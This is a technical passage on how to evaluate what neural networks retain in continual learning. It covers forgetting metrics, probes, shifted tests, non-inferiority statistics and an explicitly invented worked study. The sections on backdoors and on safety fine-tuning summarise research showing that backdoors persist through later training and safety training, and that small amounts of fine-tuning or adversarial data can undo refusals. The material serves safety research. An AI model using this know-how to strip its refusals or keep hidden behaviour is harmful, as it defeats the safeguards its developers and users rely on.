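A network can also learn a broad skill and later keep only the part that its old test measures. Ruiz, Tuytelaars and colleagues found this in *Near-Zero Forgetting Is Not Enough* (2026), which studied Pi0, a vision-language-action model that turns camera images and written instructions into robot movements. They fine-tuned it on four sequences of ten simulated tasks, such as putting a bowl on a plate. They used replay instead of protecting weights, drawing half of every training batch for each new task from stored recordings of earlier tasks.

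After each task, the researchers tested the robot on everything it had learned so far, both in ordinary scenes and in altered ones. The alterations changed the background, lighting, camera position, object layout, wording of the instruction or starting position of the robot, or added noise to its sensors. If $S_{k,i}$ is the success rate on task $i$ after training on task $k$, with $N$ tasks numbered from zero, forgetting of task $i$ is

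$$\text{NBT}_i = \frac{1}{N-i-1}\sum_{k=i+1}^{N-1}\left(S_{i,i} - S_{k,i}\right)$$

This is the average drop across all later checkpoints. Unlike with BWT, a positive number means forgetting. The table gives averages over each sequence's ten tasks:

| Task sequence | Ordinary scenes, just learned | Ordinary scenes, forgetting | Altered scenes, just learned | Altered scenes, forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
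| Spatial | 0.79 | 0.026 | 0.52 | 0.40 |
| Object | 0.91 | −0.005 | 0.64 | 0.48 |
| Goal | 0.72 | −0.017 | 0.47 | 0.42 |
| LIBERO-10 | 0.56 | −0.036 | 0.18 | 0.16 |

The robot lost almost none of its ability in ordinary scenes, and even improved slightly there in three of the sequences, but it lost most of its ability in altered scenes, often within one or two further tasks.

LIBERO-10, the hardest sequence, had little success in altered scenes to lose, so its measured forgetting there is the lowest. The average counts the last task as zero because no task follows it, which limits measured forgetting to about nine-tenths of the success rate just after learning. That limit is 0.16 for LIBERO-10 and 0.42 for Goal. The measured losses match these limits, so almost no success in altered scenes remained in either sequence.

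The robot could handle many altered scenes just after learning a task, but later training removed that ability. The results therefore show a skill narrowing, not a preserved shortcut. Success in ordinary scenes may have survived because the stored recordings came only from those scenes. Replaying recordings from varied scenes would test this. The study covers one model, one replay method and one random seed.

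Ruiz and colleagues then used linear probes to test whether the model's activations still contained the information needed for the task. One set of probes predicted the three-dimensional position of the robot's wrist, and the other predicted the position of the object the robot had to move. The wrist's position is easier to predict because the model receives measurements of the robot's posture as input. The model has to infer the object's position from images, so predicting it is a better test of the visual information in the activations.

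For each target, the researchers compared three kinds of probe: one trained and tested on ordinary scenes, one trained on ordinary scenes but tested on altered ones, and one trained and tested on altered scenes. The second kind did worst in 96.6 per cent of comparisons for the wrist and 92.9 per cent for the object. For the object, its median $R^2$ was −1.32 on the model's combined image and language features and −3.33 on its action features. Always predicting the average position would score zero. Probes trained and tested on altered scenes did much better in most cases, although usually not as well as those trained and tested on ordinary scenes.

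The researchers conclude that the information is still there but arranged differently, so a readout learned in ordinary scenes no longer works. This is the readout misalignment described earlier. But the transferred wrist probe was worst so often that it must also have been worst for most tasks just after the robot learned them, when the robot still succeeded in many altered scenes. Misalignment can therefore explain the later collapse only if it grew during training. The probes also had no penalty on large weights, which can make predictions on unfamiliar activations far off and may account for some of the very negative scores.

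Other measurements suggest a common cause for the failures. In the Spatial and Object sequences, the model kept some success on much the same tasks and checkpoints under every kind of alteration, with average correlations of 0.73 and 0.82. The vision encoder's activations changed about as little in altered scenes as in ordinary ones, while the part of the model that produces movements changed most.

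### Stable neurons and backdoors

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Ordinary test images don't contain the trigger, so neither average accuracy nor BWT would reveal whether the behaviour survived.

A measurement in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks in Continual Learning* (Guo, Kumar and Tourani, 2024) suggests why a backdoor might persist through later tasks. They trained a ResNet-18 on five CIFAR-10 tasks with A-GEM, a version of GEM that needs less computation and does not penalize weight changes. After the first task, they used Fisher scores to pick 200 important neurons and picked another 200 at random. Over the later tasks, the weights of the important neurons changed by an average of 0.05, and those of the random neurons by 0.36.

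The neurons that mattered for the first task were therefore far more stable even without a penalty. If an unwanted behaviour depends on such neurons, this stability could help preserve it. But the comparison measured only how far the weights moved, so it doesn't show whether any behaviour survived.

### Safety training after further fine-tuning

Developers train language models to decline harmful requests, and customers often then fine-tune those models on their own data. In *Unforgotten Safety*, Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) treat this as continual learning, with safety training as task A and the customer's data as task B. They applied EWC, Learning without Forgetting, A-GEM, DER and other methods to Llama 2, Mistral and Gemma models, using mathematics, film reviews or code as task B. These methods consistently left the models less likely to comply with harmful requests than standard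 fine-tuning did. DER, which stores safety examples together with the model's original outputs on them, worked best.

The counterexample by Ma and colleagues shows that a series of steps permitted by A-GEM's rule can still raise the loss on stored safety examples. Alssum and colleagues therefore claim too much when they describe the rule as formally ensuring that this loss doesn't rise.

Such methods are needed because even ordinary fine-tuning can weaken safety behaviour. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on ordinary mathematics problems weakened refusals substantially, though less than fine-tuning on harmful data did. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) found that the training examples with the largest gradients caused most of the damage, and that leaving them out preserved more of the safety behaviour.

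Behaviour that survives may still be shallow. Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, argue that models often learn to refuse by attaching a stock phrase to a wide range of requests. Half of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's answers to 1,000 harmful requests began with "I cannot provide information". In a training experiment, a model learned to give a fixed refusal within about 100 steps, and learned to answer harmful requests with a fixed but unrelated sentence just as fast.

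This shows that the wording of a refusal can be arbitrary, but not that the model's detection of harmful requests is. The training data also contained harmless requests, and the fixed sentence appeared on new harmful ones as well. A model that answered every harmful request with an unrelated sentence would still have to recognise those requests.

Zhang and colleagues also compared how well different kinds of safety answers lasted. They trained models either on fixed refusals or on answers that explained what was wrong with each request, then fine-tuned them further on harmless data. The test used AdvBench, a separate set of harmful requests, so it did not depend on familiar prompts. The harmful rate is the share of answers that scored at least 3 on a five-point scale of harm. The last column, calculated from these rates, divides the final share of safe answers by the share before further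 fine-tuning:

| Safety data | Type of answer | Harmful rate after safety training | Harmful rate at the end | Safe answers kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do Not Answer | Fixed refusal | 49.3% | 74.8% | 50% |
| Do Not Answer | Explanation | 28.8% | 58.7% | 58% |
| SorryBench | Fixed refusal | 23.9% | 86.5% | 18% |
| SorryBench | Explanation | 10.5% | 70.1% | 33% |
| BeaverTails | Fixed refusal | 41.9% | 79.8% | 35% |
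| BeaverTails | Explanation | 35.1% | 60.6% | 61% |

Models trained on explanations ended up safer than those trained on fixed refusals in all three settings, but much of their lead was there before the further fine-tuning. With Do Not Answer, their harmful rate rose by more points than that of the fixed-refusal models. They kept a larger share of their safe answers in every setting, but still gave harmful answers to most of the test requests at the end. Measuring how much of the safety added by training survived would also require each model's score from before safety training. The explanations differed from the fixed refusals in both length and content, so the comparison can't show why their effect lasted longer.

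*Beyond Safe Data* (2026) summarises earlier evidence that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of an answer. It also cites findings that implanted backdoors persisted through safety training and that as few as ten adversarial examples were enough to undo a model's refusals. How long a behaviour lasts therefore doesn't reliably indicate whether its trainers wanted it.

When importance scores are computed on safety examples, EWC protects whatever produced the refusals on those examples. If a model refuses mainly because of alarming words, EWC could preserve a word detector, and the model would still pass a test made of similar prompts. Better tests would include harmful requests in innocuous language and harmless requests with alarming words, such as how to kill a frozen computer program. Testers could also start the model's answer with a few neutral words and check whether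 it still declines, to see whether the behaviour extends beyond the opening.

### Shifted test sets

A shifted test set keeps the intended rule but changes what usually accompanies it, for example by showing cows on beaches and camels on grass. *Confounder-Free Continual Learning via Recursive Feature Normalization* (2025) uses a graded version of this test, varying the misleading signal from fully present to absent. The network depends on the signal if accuracy falls as the signal weakens, and probably doesn't if accuracy stays level.

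A low score on shifted images does not prove that a network relies on a shortcut, because the new images may be harder for any network. Researchers can check this by training a comparison network on varied backgrounds to see what score is achievable on those images. The 97 per cent that Busch and colleagues obtained by training on clean images provided this comparison.

*Semantic Concept Steering Breaks the Explanation Drift Loop in Continual Learning* (2026) points out that standard continual learning benchmarks rarely test whether a network relies on misleading cues. It adds tests in which the misleading cue is skin tone or injected noise. It also compares the image regions that explain a network's answers with human-drawn outlines of birds and their parts, which can reveal that a bird classifier relies on branches.

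### Counterfactual inputs

A counterfactual input changes the cue and leaves everything else in the image alone. The measure that Lee and colleagues used in their colour experiment, the bias-flipped misclassification rate, works this way:

$$\text{BMR} = \frac{\text{correct answers that become wrong when only the cue changes}}{\text{all answers that were correct before the change}}$$

Suppose a network recognises 98 of 100 cows on grass. If replacing the grass with sand makes 90 of those 98 answers wrong, 92 per cent of the correct answers are lost. Keeping the grass and replacing the cow with a camel tests whether the network responds to the animal. Editing an image can itself affect the network's answers, so the researcher should also paste the cow onto a different patch of grass, which should change few answers.

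Masking a cue is simpler but can give misleading results. In *Diagnosing Shortcut-Induced Rigidity in Continual Learning*, Gu and Shi (2025) trained networks on eight broad categories of CIFAR-100 images and then on four new ones. Every image in two of the new categories had a small magenta patch in the corner. Covering the patch with a black square lowered accuracy from 62.8 to 60.8 per cent in a network trained only on the new categories, but raised it from 60.1 to 67.6 per cent in a network trained on both sets with DER++.

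The patch therefore seems to have distracted the second network. Both categories had the same patch, so it couldn't help to tell them apart. A black square is itself a new cue, so restoring the original pixels would be a cleaner edit. Because the patch first appeared in the second phase, the experiment also can't show whether protection preserves a shortcut from an earlier task.

### Comparison with the checkpoint

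Running the same shifted or counterfactual test on the checkpoint and on the final network helps to separate an old flaw from a new one:

| Checkpoint | Final network | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Fails | Fails | Later training left the flaw in place |
| Passes | Fails | The skill narrowed, or the network picked up a new shortcut |
| Fails | Passes | Later training repaired the flaw |

The cow classifier belongs in the top row, and Pi0 belongs in the middle row for the altered scenes it could handle at first. When both networks fail, the researcher should check that they fail on the same images and because of the same cue, since a network could stop relying on grass and start relying on fences. To test the effect of protection, the researcher should again compare the protected network with an unprotected one trained on the same tasks. If the unprotected network's bias-flipped misclassification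 rate is just as high, protection made no difference.

A network corrected for a shortcut may still contain it. *BiasFlow* (2026) took classifiers trained to detect blond hair, several of them by methods designed to reduce bias, and trained them for another 30 epochs on the original biased photographs. It then measured each classifier's accuracy on the group of people for whom it did worst. A classifier corrected by deep feature reweighting, which retrains only the last layer, scored 43.7 per cent, close to the 40.9 per cent of an ordinary classifier after the same extra training. With an added penalty designed to remove the shortcut from the earlier layers, it scored 63.5 per cent. Passing a test on shifted data once is therefore weak evidence that a network will still pass it after more training.

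Removing a shortcut can also be measured as forgetting. *ErrorEraser* (2025) argues that continual learning sometimes needs intentional forgetting, because biases learned in one task can spread to others. Suppose later training makes the cow classifier ignore the background and rely on body shape, which gives the right answer in 90 per cent of images. Its accuracy on cows on sand rises from 0 to 90 per cent, but its accuracy on the old test set falls from 100 to 90 per cent, so BWT records a loss of 10 points.

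## A validation test from start to finish

Backward transfer can miss a flaw and can give a lower score when the flaw is repaired, so researchers who want to know what a network kept need several measures, chosen together before training starts. The study below and all its numbers are invented.

### Design

A researcher trains a small image classifier to recognize ten kinds of animal (task A) and saves a checkpoint. The researcher then trains three copies of the checkpoint to recognize ten kinds of vehicle (task B), using a separate output head. The plain copy has no protection, the protected copy has an EWC penalty, and the shuffled copy has the same penalty but with the importance scores shuffled within each layer. The researcher runs the whole procedure with ten random seeds, which set the starting weights and the order of the training images. This gives ten checkpoints and thirty copies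 trained on task B.

### Matching on new-task learning

The three copies must learn task B about equally well, because a network that learns less also forgets less. As *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025) points out, keeping the model fixed minimises forgetting.

The plain copy needs careful tuning too, because almost any protection would look good next to a badly tuned one. In *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) fine-tuned the language model Qwen2.5-7B to use software tools. Two training settings differed by 1.03 points on the new task but by 9.27 points on a set of older abilities. The setting that kept more used a lower learning rate and smaller batches, without any protection. On science questions, choosing the settings by new-task score alone raised that score by 2.2 points but lowered older abilities by 7.1 points.

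In the invented study, the researcher tries the same learning rates in all three conditions and several penalty strengths in the two with a penalty. This search uses separate seeds and images. Among the settings that reach at least 80 per cent on task B, the researcher picks the one that keeps the most accuracy on task A.

Setting the requirement at a value other than 80 per cent could change the ranking. Joshi and colleagues used questions from the American bar exam to compare ordinary fine-tuning with self-distillation, in which the model learns from a copy of itself that has seen the answer. When they allowed at most 2 points of forgetting, fine-tuning gained 7.3 points on the new task and self-distillation gained 8.6. When they allowed up to 3 points, fine-tuning still gained 7.3, but self-distillation gained 18.5.

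*Functional compatibility as a determinant of persistent neural learning* (2026) reports a similar dependence within one method. On an object-recognition dataset, a cautious setting cut forgetting by 69 per cent but left final test accuracy 0.5 points below that of unprotected training. A looser setting cut forgetting by 28 per cent and left final accuracy 0.2 points above that of unprotected training. The researcher should therefore repeat the comparison with a stricter and a looser requirement on task B.

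### Results

These are averages over the ten seeds:

| Measure | Checkpoint | Plain | Protected | Shuffled scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task B accuracy | – | 82% | 81% | 81% |
| Task A accuracy | 90% | 55% | 86% | 85% |
| Probe accuracy on task A | 92% | 70% | 88% | 87% |
| Corrected probe retention | 100% | 45% | 90% | 88% |
| Checkpoint features matched | 90% | 36% | 78% | 60% |
| Ablation effect (points) | 30 | 8 | 12 | 11 |
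| Task A accuracy, shifted images | 72% | 40% | 54% | 53% |

Protection raises accuracy on task A by 31 points over plain training. Shuffled protection raises it by 30, so choosing the weights by their importance adds only one point.

Corrected retention subtracts the 52 per cent that a probe scores on the untrained network. For the protected copy, it is (88 − 52) / (92 − 52), or 90 per cent. The researcher also trains networks on task B alone, and an animal probe scores 64 per cent on these networks. The protected copy scores 24 points higher, which is 60 per cent of the checkpoint's 40-point lead over the untrained network. The other 30 percentage points of apparent retention could come from features that the network would have learned from the vehicles anyway.

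For the feature match, the researcher uses features that recur across several SAEs trained on the checkpoint. A feature counts as matched if an SAE trained on the later network has a feature that responds to mostly the same animal photographs. A fresh SAE trained on the unchanged checkpoint matches 90 per cent of these features, which is the practical ceiling. SAEs trained on networks that learned only task B match 20 per cent.

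The ablation effect is the fall in task A accuracy when the researcher removes the 5 per cent of units with the highest true importance scores, minus the average fall from removing matched groups of other units. The plain copy has little accuracy left to lose, so its ablation effect of 8 is hard to interpret. The shifted images show the same animals against unusual backgrounds. A comparison network trained on varied backgrounds scores 84 per cent on them, so they are not too hard to classify.

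### Acceptance rules and non-inferiority

Suppose the researcher had estimated that protection lowered the score on task A by 4 points, with a 95 per cent interval from a loss of 10 to a gain of 2. The interval includes zero, so the loss is not statistically significant, but a loss of 10 points is also consistent with the data. If "no significant loss" counted as preservation, researchers could more easily claim to have preserved a skill by running a small, noisy study.

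A non-inferiority test reverses the burden of proof by assuming that the loss is unacceptably large unless the data rule that out. *What to make of non-inferiority and equivalence testing with a post-specified margin?* (2018) explains that the researcher must choose the margin, the largest loss that would not matter, before seeing the data. With a large enough margin, almost any network would pass.

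Krishnamachari (2026), in *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers*, recommends basing the margin on something outside the experiment, such as a service requirement or a known noise level, instead of picking a round number. The study's precision also limits how small the margin can be. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) used a 2-point accuracy margin because its paired comparisons were not precise enough for a smaller one.

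Before training, the researcher in the invented study writes down the claims and thresholds below. A claim is supported if the whole 95 per cent interval lies on the claimed side of its threshold, refuted if the whole interval lies on the other side, and undecided otherwise.

| Claim about the protected copy | Result that would refute it | Estimate (95% interval) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| It learned task B about as well as the plain copy | More than 2 points worse | −1.0 (−1.7 to −0.3) | Supported |
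| It kept its behaviour on familiar images | More than 5 points lost | −4.0 (−4.7 to −3.3) | Supported |
| Information about the animals is still decodable | Corrected retention below 80% | 90% (86 to 94) | Supported |
| It has mostly the same features | Fewer than 70% matched | 78% (73 to 83) | Supported |
| Task A still depends on the protected units | Ablation effect below 20 points | 12.0 (8.4 to 15.6) | Refuted |
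| It generalises as well as the checkpoint did | More than 5 points lost on shifted images | −18.0 (−21.6 to −14.4) | Refuted |
| True scores preserve accuracy better than shuffled ones | No gain over shuffled scores | +1.0 (−0.4 to 2.4) | Undecided |

The row on familiar images passes even though its interval excludes zero. Protection reduced accuracy, but by less than the 5 points the researcher had decided to tolerate. Readers who prefer a stricter limit can check the interval against it.

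Ma and colleagues used a rule of this kind in their language-model experiments, with a margin of 3 points on the new task. Replay passed on Mistral, with an estimated gain of 1.15 points over plain fine-tuning and an interval from −2.88 to 5.19. The constraint with fresh gradients from 48 examples did not pass, with an estimated difference of −5.90 points and an interval from −20.83 to 9.02. They note that failing the test does not prove harm. One of the eight constrained runs had failed to learn the new task, which probably explains much of the interval's width. They kept that run in the analysis, and dropping it would have made the method look better.

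They also judged every run separately. A run passed only if it learned the new task and stayed within fixed limits on several measures of old behaviour, both overall and in each category. Of 256 runs, 171 passed, 84 failed on old behaviour and one failed on the new task. Plain fine-tuning of Qwen kept almost all the old answers on average, yet only three of its eight runs passed.

### Seeds as the unit of replication

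The intervals in the invented study come from ten numbers per row, one for each seed. For the effect of choosing the weights, the researcher subtracts the shuffled copy's accuracy from the protected copy's within each seed, since both started from the same checkpoint. These ten differences average 1.0 point with a standard deviation of 2.0. The interval is

$$1.0 \pm 2.262 \times \frac{2.0}{\sqrt{10}} = 1.0 \pm 1.4$$

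where 2.262 is the multiplier from Student's *t* distribution for ten observations.

The test set has 2,000 photographs, so ten seeds give 20,000 answers in each condition. These answers are not independent, because the same ten pairs of networks produced them all on the same photographs. Treating them as independent gives a much narrower interval, from 0.3 to 1.7, which would seem to show that the true scores help. Krishnamachari calls this mistake pseudoreplication. It can matter a great deal in continual learning, because Ning and colleagues found that, for their least stable methods, variation between training runs contributed about three times as much uncertainty as the choice of test examples.

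Ten seeds are Krishnamachari's practical minimum, and they are too few here. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true difference $\Delta$ when the paired differences have standard deviation $s$, a study needs roughly

$$n \approx 8\left(\frac{s}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

seeds. For a difference of 1 point and a standard deviation of 2, that is 32.

The researcher also can't conclude that the choice of weights makes no difference. That claim needs an equivalence test, in which the whole interval must fall within a margin on both sides of zero. With a margin of 2 points fixed beforehand, the interval from −0.4 to 2.4 narrowly fails. It would pass with a margin of 3 points, so the researcher has to set the margin before seeing the result. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) avoids choosing a margin by reporting the smallest one that the data support, which here would be about 2.4 points,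 using the same 95 per cent interval.

Adding measures raises the chance of a lucky pass if the researcher announces success whenever any row passes, but it makes the test stricter if every row must pass. The broad claim that protection preserved what the network learned requires every row to pass, and it fails here.

### Rows that disagree

The protected copy passes the accuracy, decodability and feature-match tests but fails the ablation and shifted-image tests. These results could all be correct, because the network may have kept its animal features while its output head came to rely on other units, including some that respond to backgrounds. As with the cows on grass, testing on familiar photographs would hardly reveal this change.

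But that explanation is a guess. Training on task B could instead have lowered the ablation effect by creating backups for the protected units, and the loss on shifted images could have a separate cause. To find out, the researcher could remove the protected units together with their likely backups, and swap the backgrounds of photographs that the network classifies correctly.

Using the true scores raises accuracy by only one point, an uncertain gain, but raises the feature match from 60 to 78 per cent, a difference of 18 points with an interval from 12 to 24. The difference in feature match would remain significant after correcting for comparing the two conditions on all five task A measures. This suggests that the importance scores do preserve particular features, but that the network can answer almost as well without them. Because the researcher had planned to judge the scores by accuracy,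 the feature result is a good reason to run another experiment, but not to change the verdict on this one.

The plain copy's accuracy fell to 55 per cent, while a probe still reaches 70 per cent. That probe score is only 6 points above the score for networks that never saw the animals, so the gap between probe and accuracy is weak evidence of hidden knowledge from task A.

For this architecture and pair of tasks, the results show that a penalty of this strength kept most of the accuracy on familiar images, most of the decodable information and most of the matched features. It did not keep the network's dependence on the protected units, or its full ability on unusual backgrounds. Two of the rows contradict the broader claim that EWC preserved the network's knowledge of animals. The results do not settle whether importance scores beat shuffled ones on accuracy.

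### When the old data are gone

Continual learning often starts from the premise that old data are unavailable, and most of the rows above need old images. What a researcher can still claim depends on what survives:

| What remains | What the researcher can test | Claims to drop |
|---|---|---|
| The checkpoint and a small labelled sample of old data | Every row, with less precision | Anything about categories or conditions missing from the sample |
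| The checkpoint and newly collected images of the old categories | Accuracy, probes, features and ablation on the new images | Retention on the original data, unless the new images are shown to be comparable |
| The checkpoint only | Movement of the weights, and agreement between the two networks on task B or public images | Retained accuracy, decodability or use on task A |
| The final network only | What the network can do now | Any claim that it kept or lost something |

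Testing even a small sample of older abilities is useful. Joshi and colleagues measured nine older abilities and looked for sets of three that would lead to the same choice of training settings as all nine. They used the science task to pick one set, which covered general knowledge, mathematics and refusal of harmful requests. That set then led to the same choices as all nine on the other two tasks, for both training methods. This worked because most of the abilities rose and fell together. A sample chosen this way could miss an ability that fails on its own.

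They also tried warning signs that need no old tests, but neither the distance the weights moved nor the loss on the new task noticeably distinguished runs with catastrophic forgetting from the rest. *RL's Razor* (2025) reports a better predictor, the KL divergence between the fine-tuned and original models' predictions on the new task. Computing it takes no old data. But somebody has to measure forgetting in at least some runs to learn how many points a model loses at a given divergence, and the relationship may differ for another model or task.

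A researcher who knows that the old task's data will disappear can store a summary of them first. *Does Learning Order Explain Forgetting?* (2026) stores the slope of the old loss and its main directions of curvature, then combines them with the new task's data to predict forgetting. On three datasets, for slow forgetting of well-learned tasks, these predictions tracked actual forgetting better than the EWC penalty did, with rank correlations 0.23 to 0.41 higher. Results for fast forgetting were mixed, and the method failed when the network had only half learned the old task.

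Unlabelled inputs from the old task may also keep arriving after the training set is gone. *Suitability Filter* (2025) runs a non-inferiority test on predicted correctness, an estimate of how likely each answer is to be right, so the new inputs need no labels. But after further training the estimate may no longer be reliable, and checking it requires labels.

None of these substitutes can prove that nothing was lost. *PLATE* (2026) derives an exact condition for zero forgetting, but using it requires access to the old data's distribution. The paper also proves that approximate protection can still allow some forgetting in the worst case.

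### When repeated runs cost too much

For a large model, the researcher may be able to run each condition only once. An exact McNemar test can then compare two networks on the same test images, using the images that only one of them gets right. A clear result would show that these two networks differ on images of this kind, but not that the method caused the difference, because another seed might reverse it. The researcher therefore can't make claims about the method, including the claim that importance scores beat shuffled ones.

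Training on task B several times from one checkpoint, with the images in a different order each time, takes less compute than repeating the whole study. The intervals then cover variation only in the second stage of training, so the conclusion applies only to that checkpoint. Controls that don't require retraining the network, such as probes trained on shuffled labels or ablations of random groups of units, are still practical when compute is limited.

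A researcher who is willing to assume that the result carries over to larger models can run the missing repetitions on smaller ones. Joshi and colleagues' main findings held when they moved from a model with 7 billion parameters to one with 14 billion, and the same three abilities were still a good guide for choosing settings. That is only one doubling within one family of models, so a claim about a much larger model would still need at least one run on that model.
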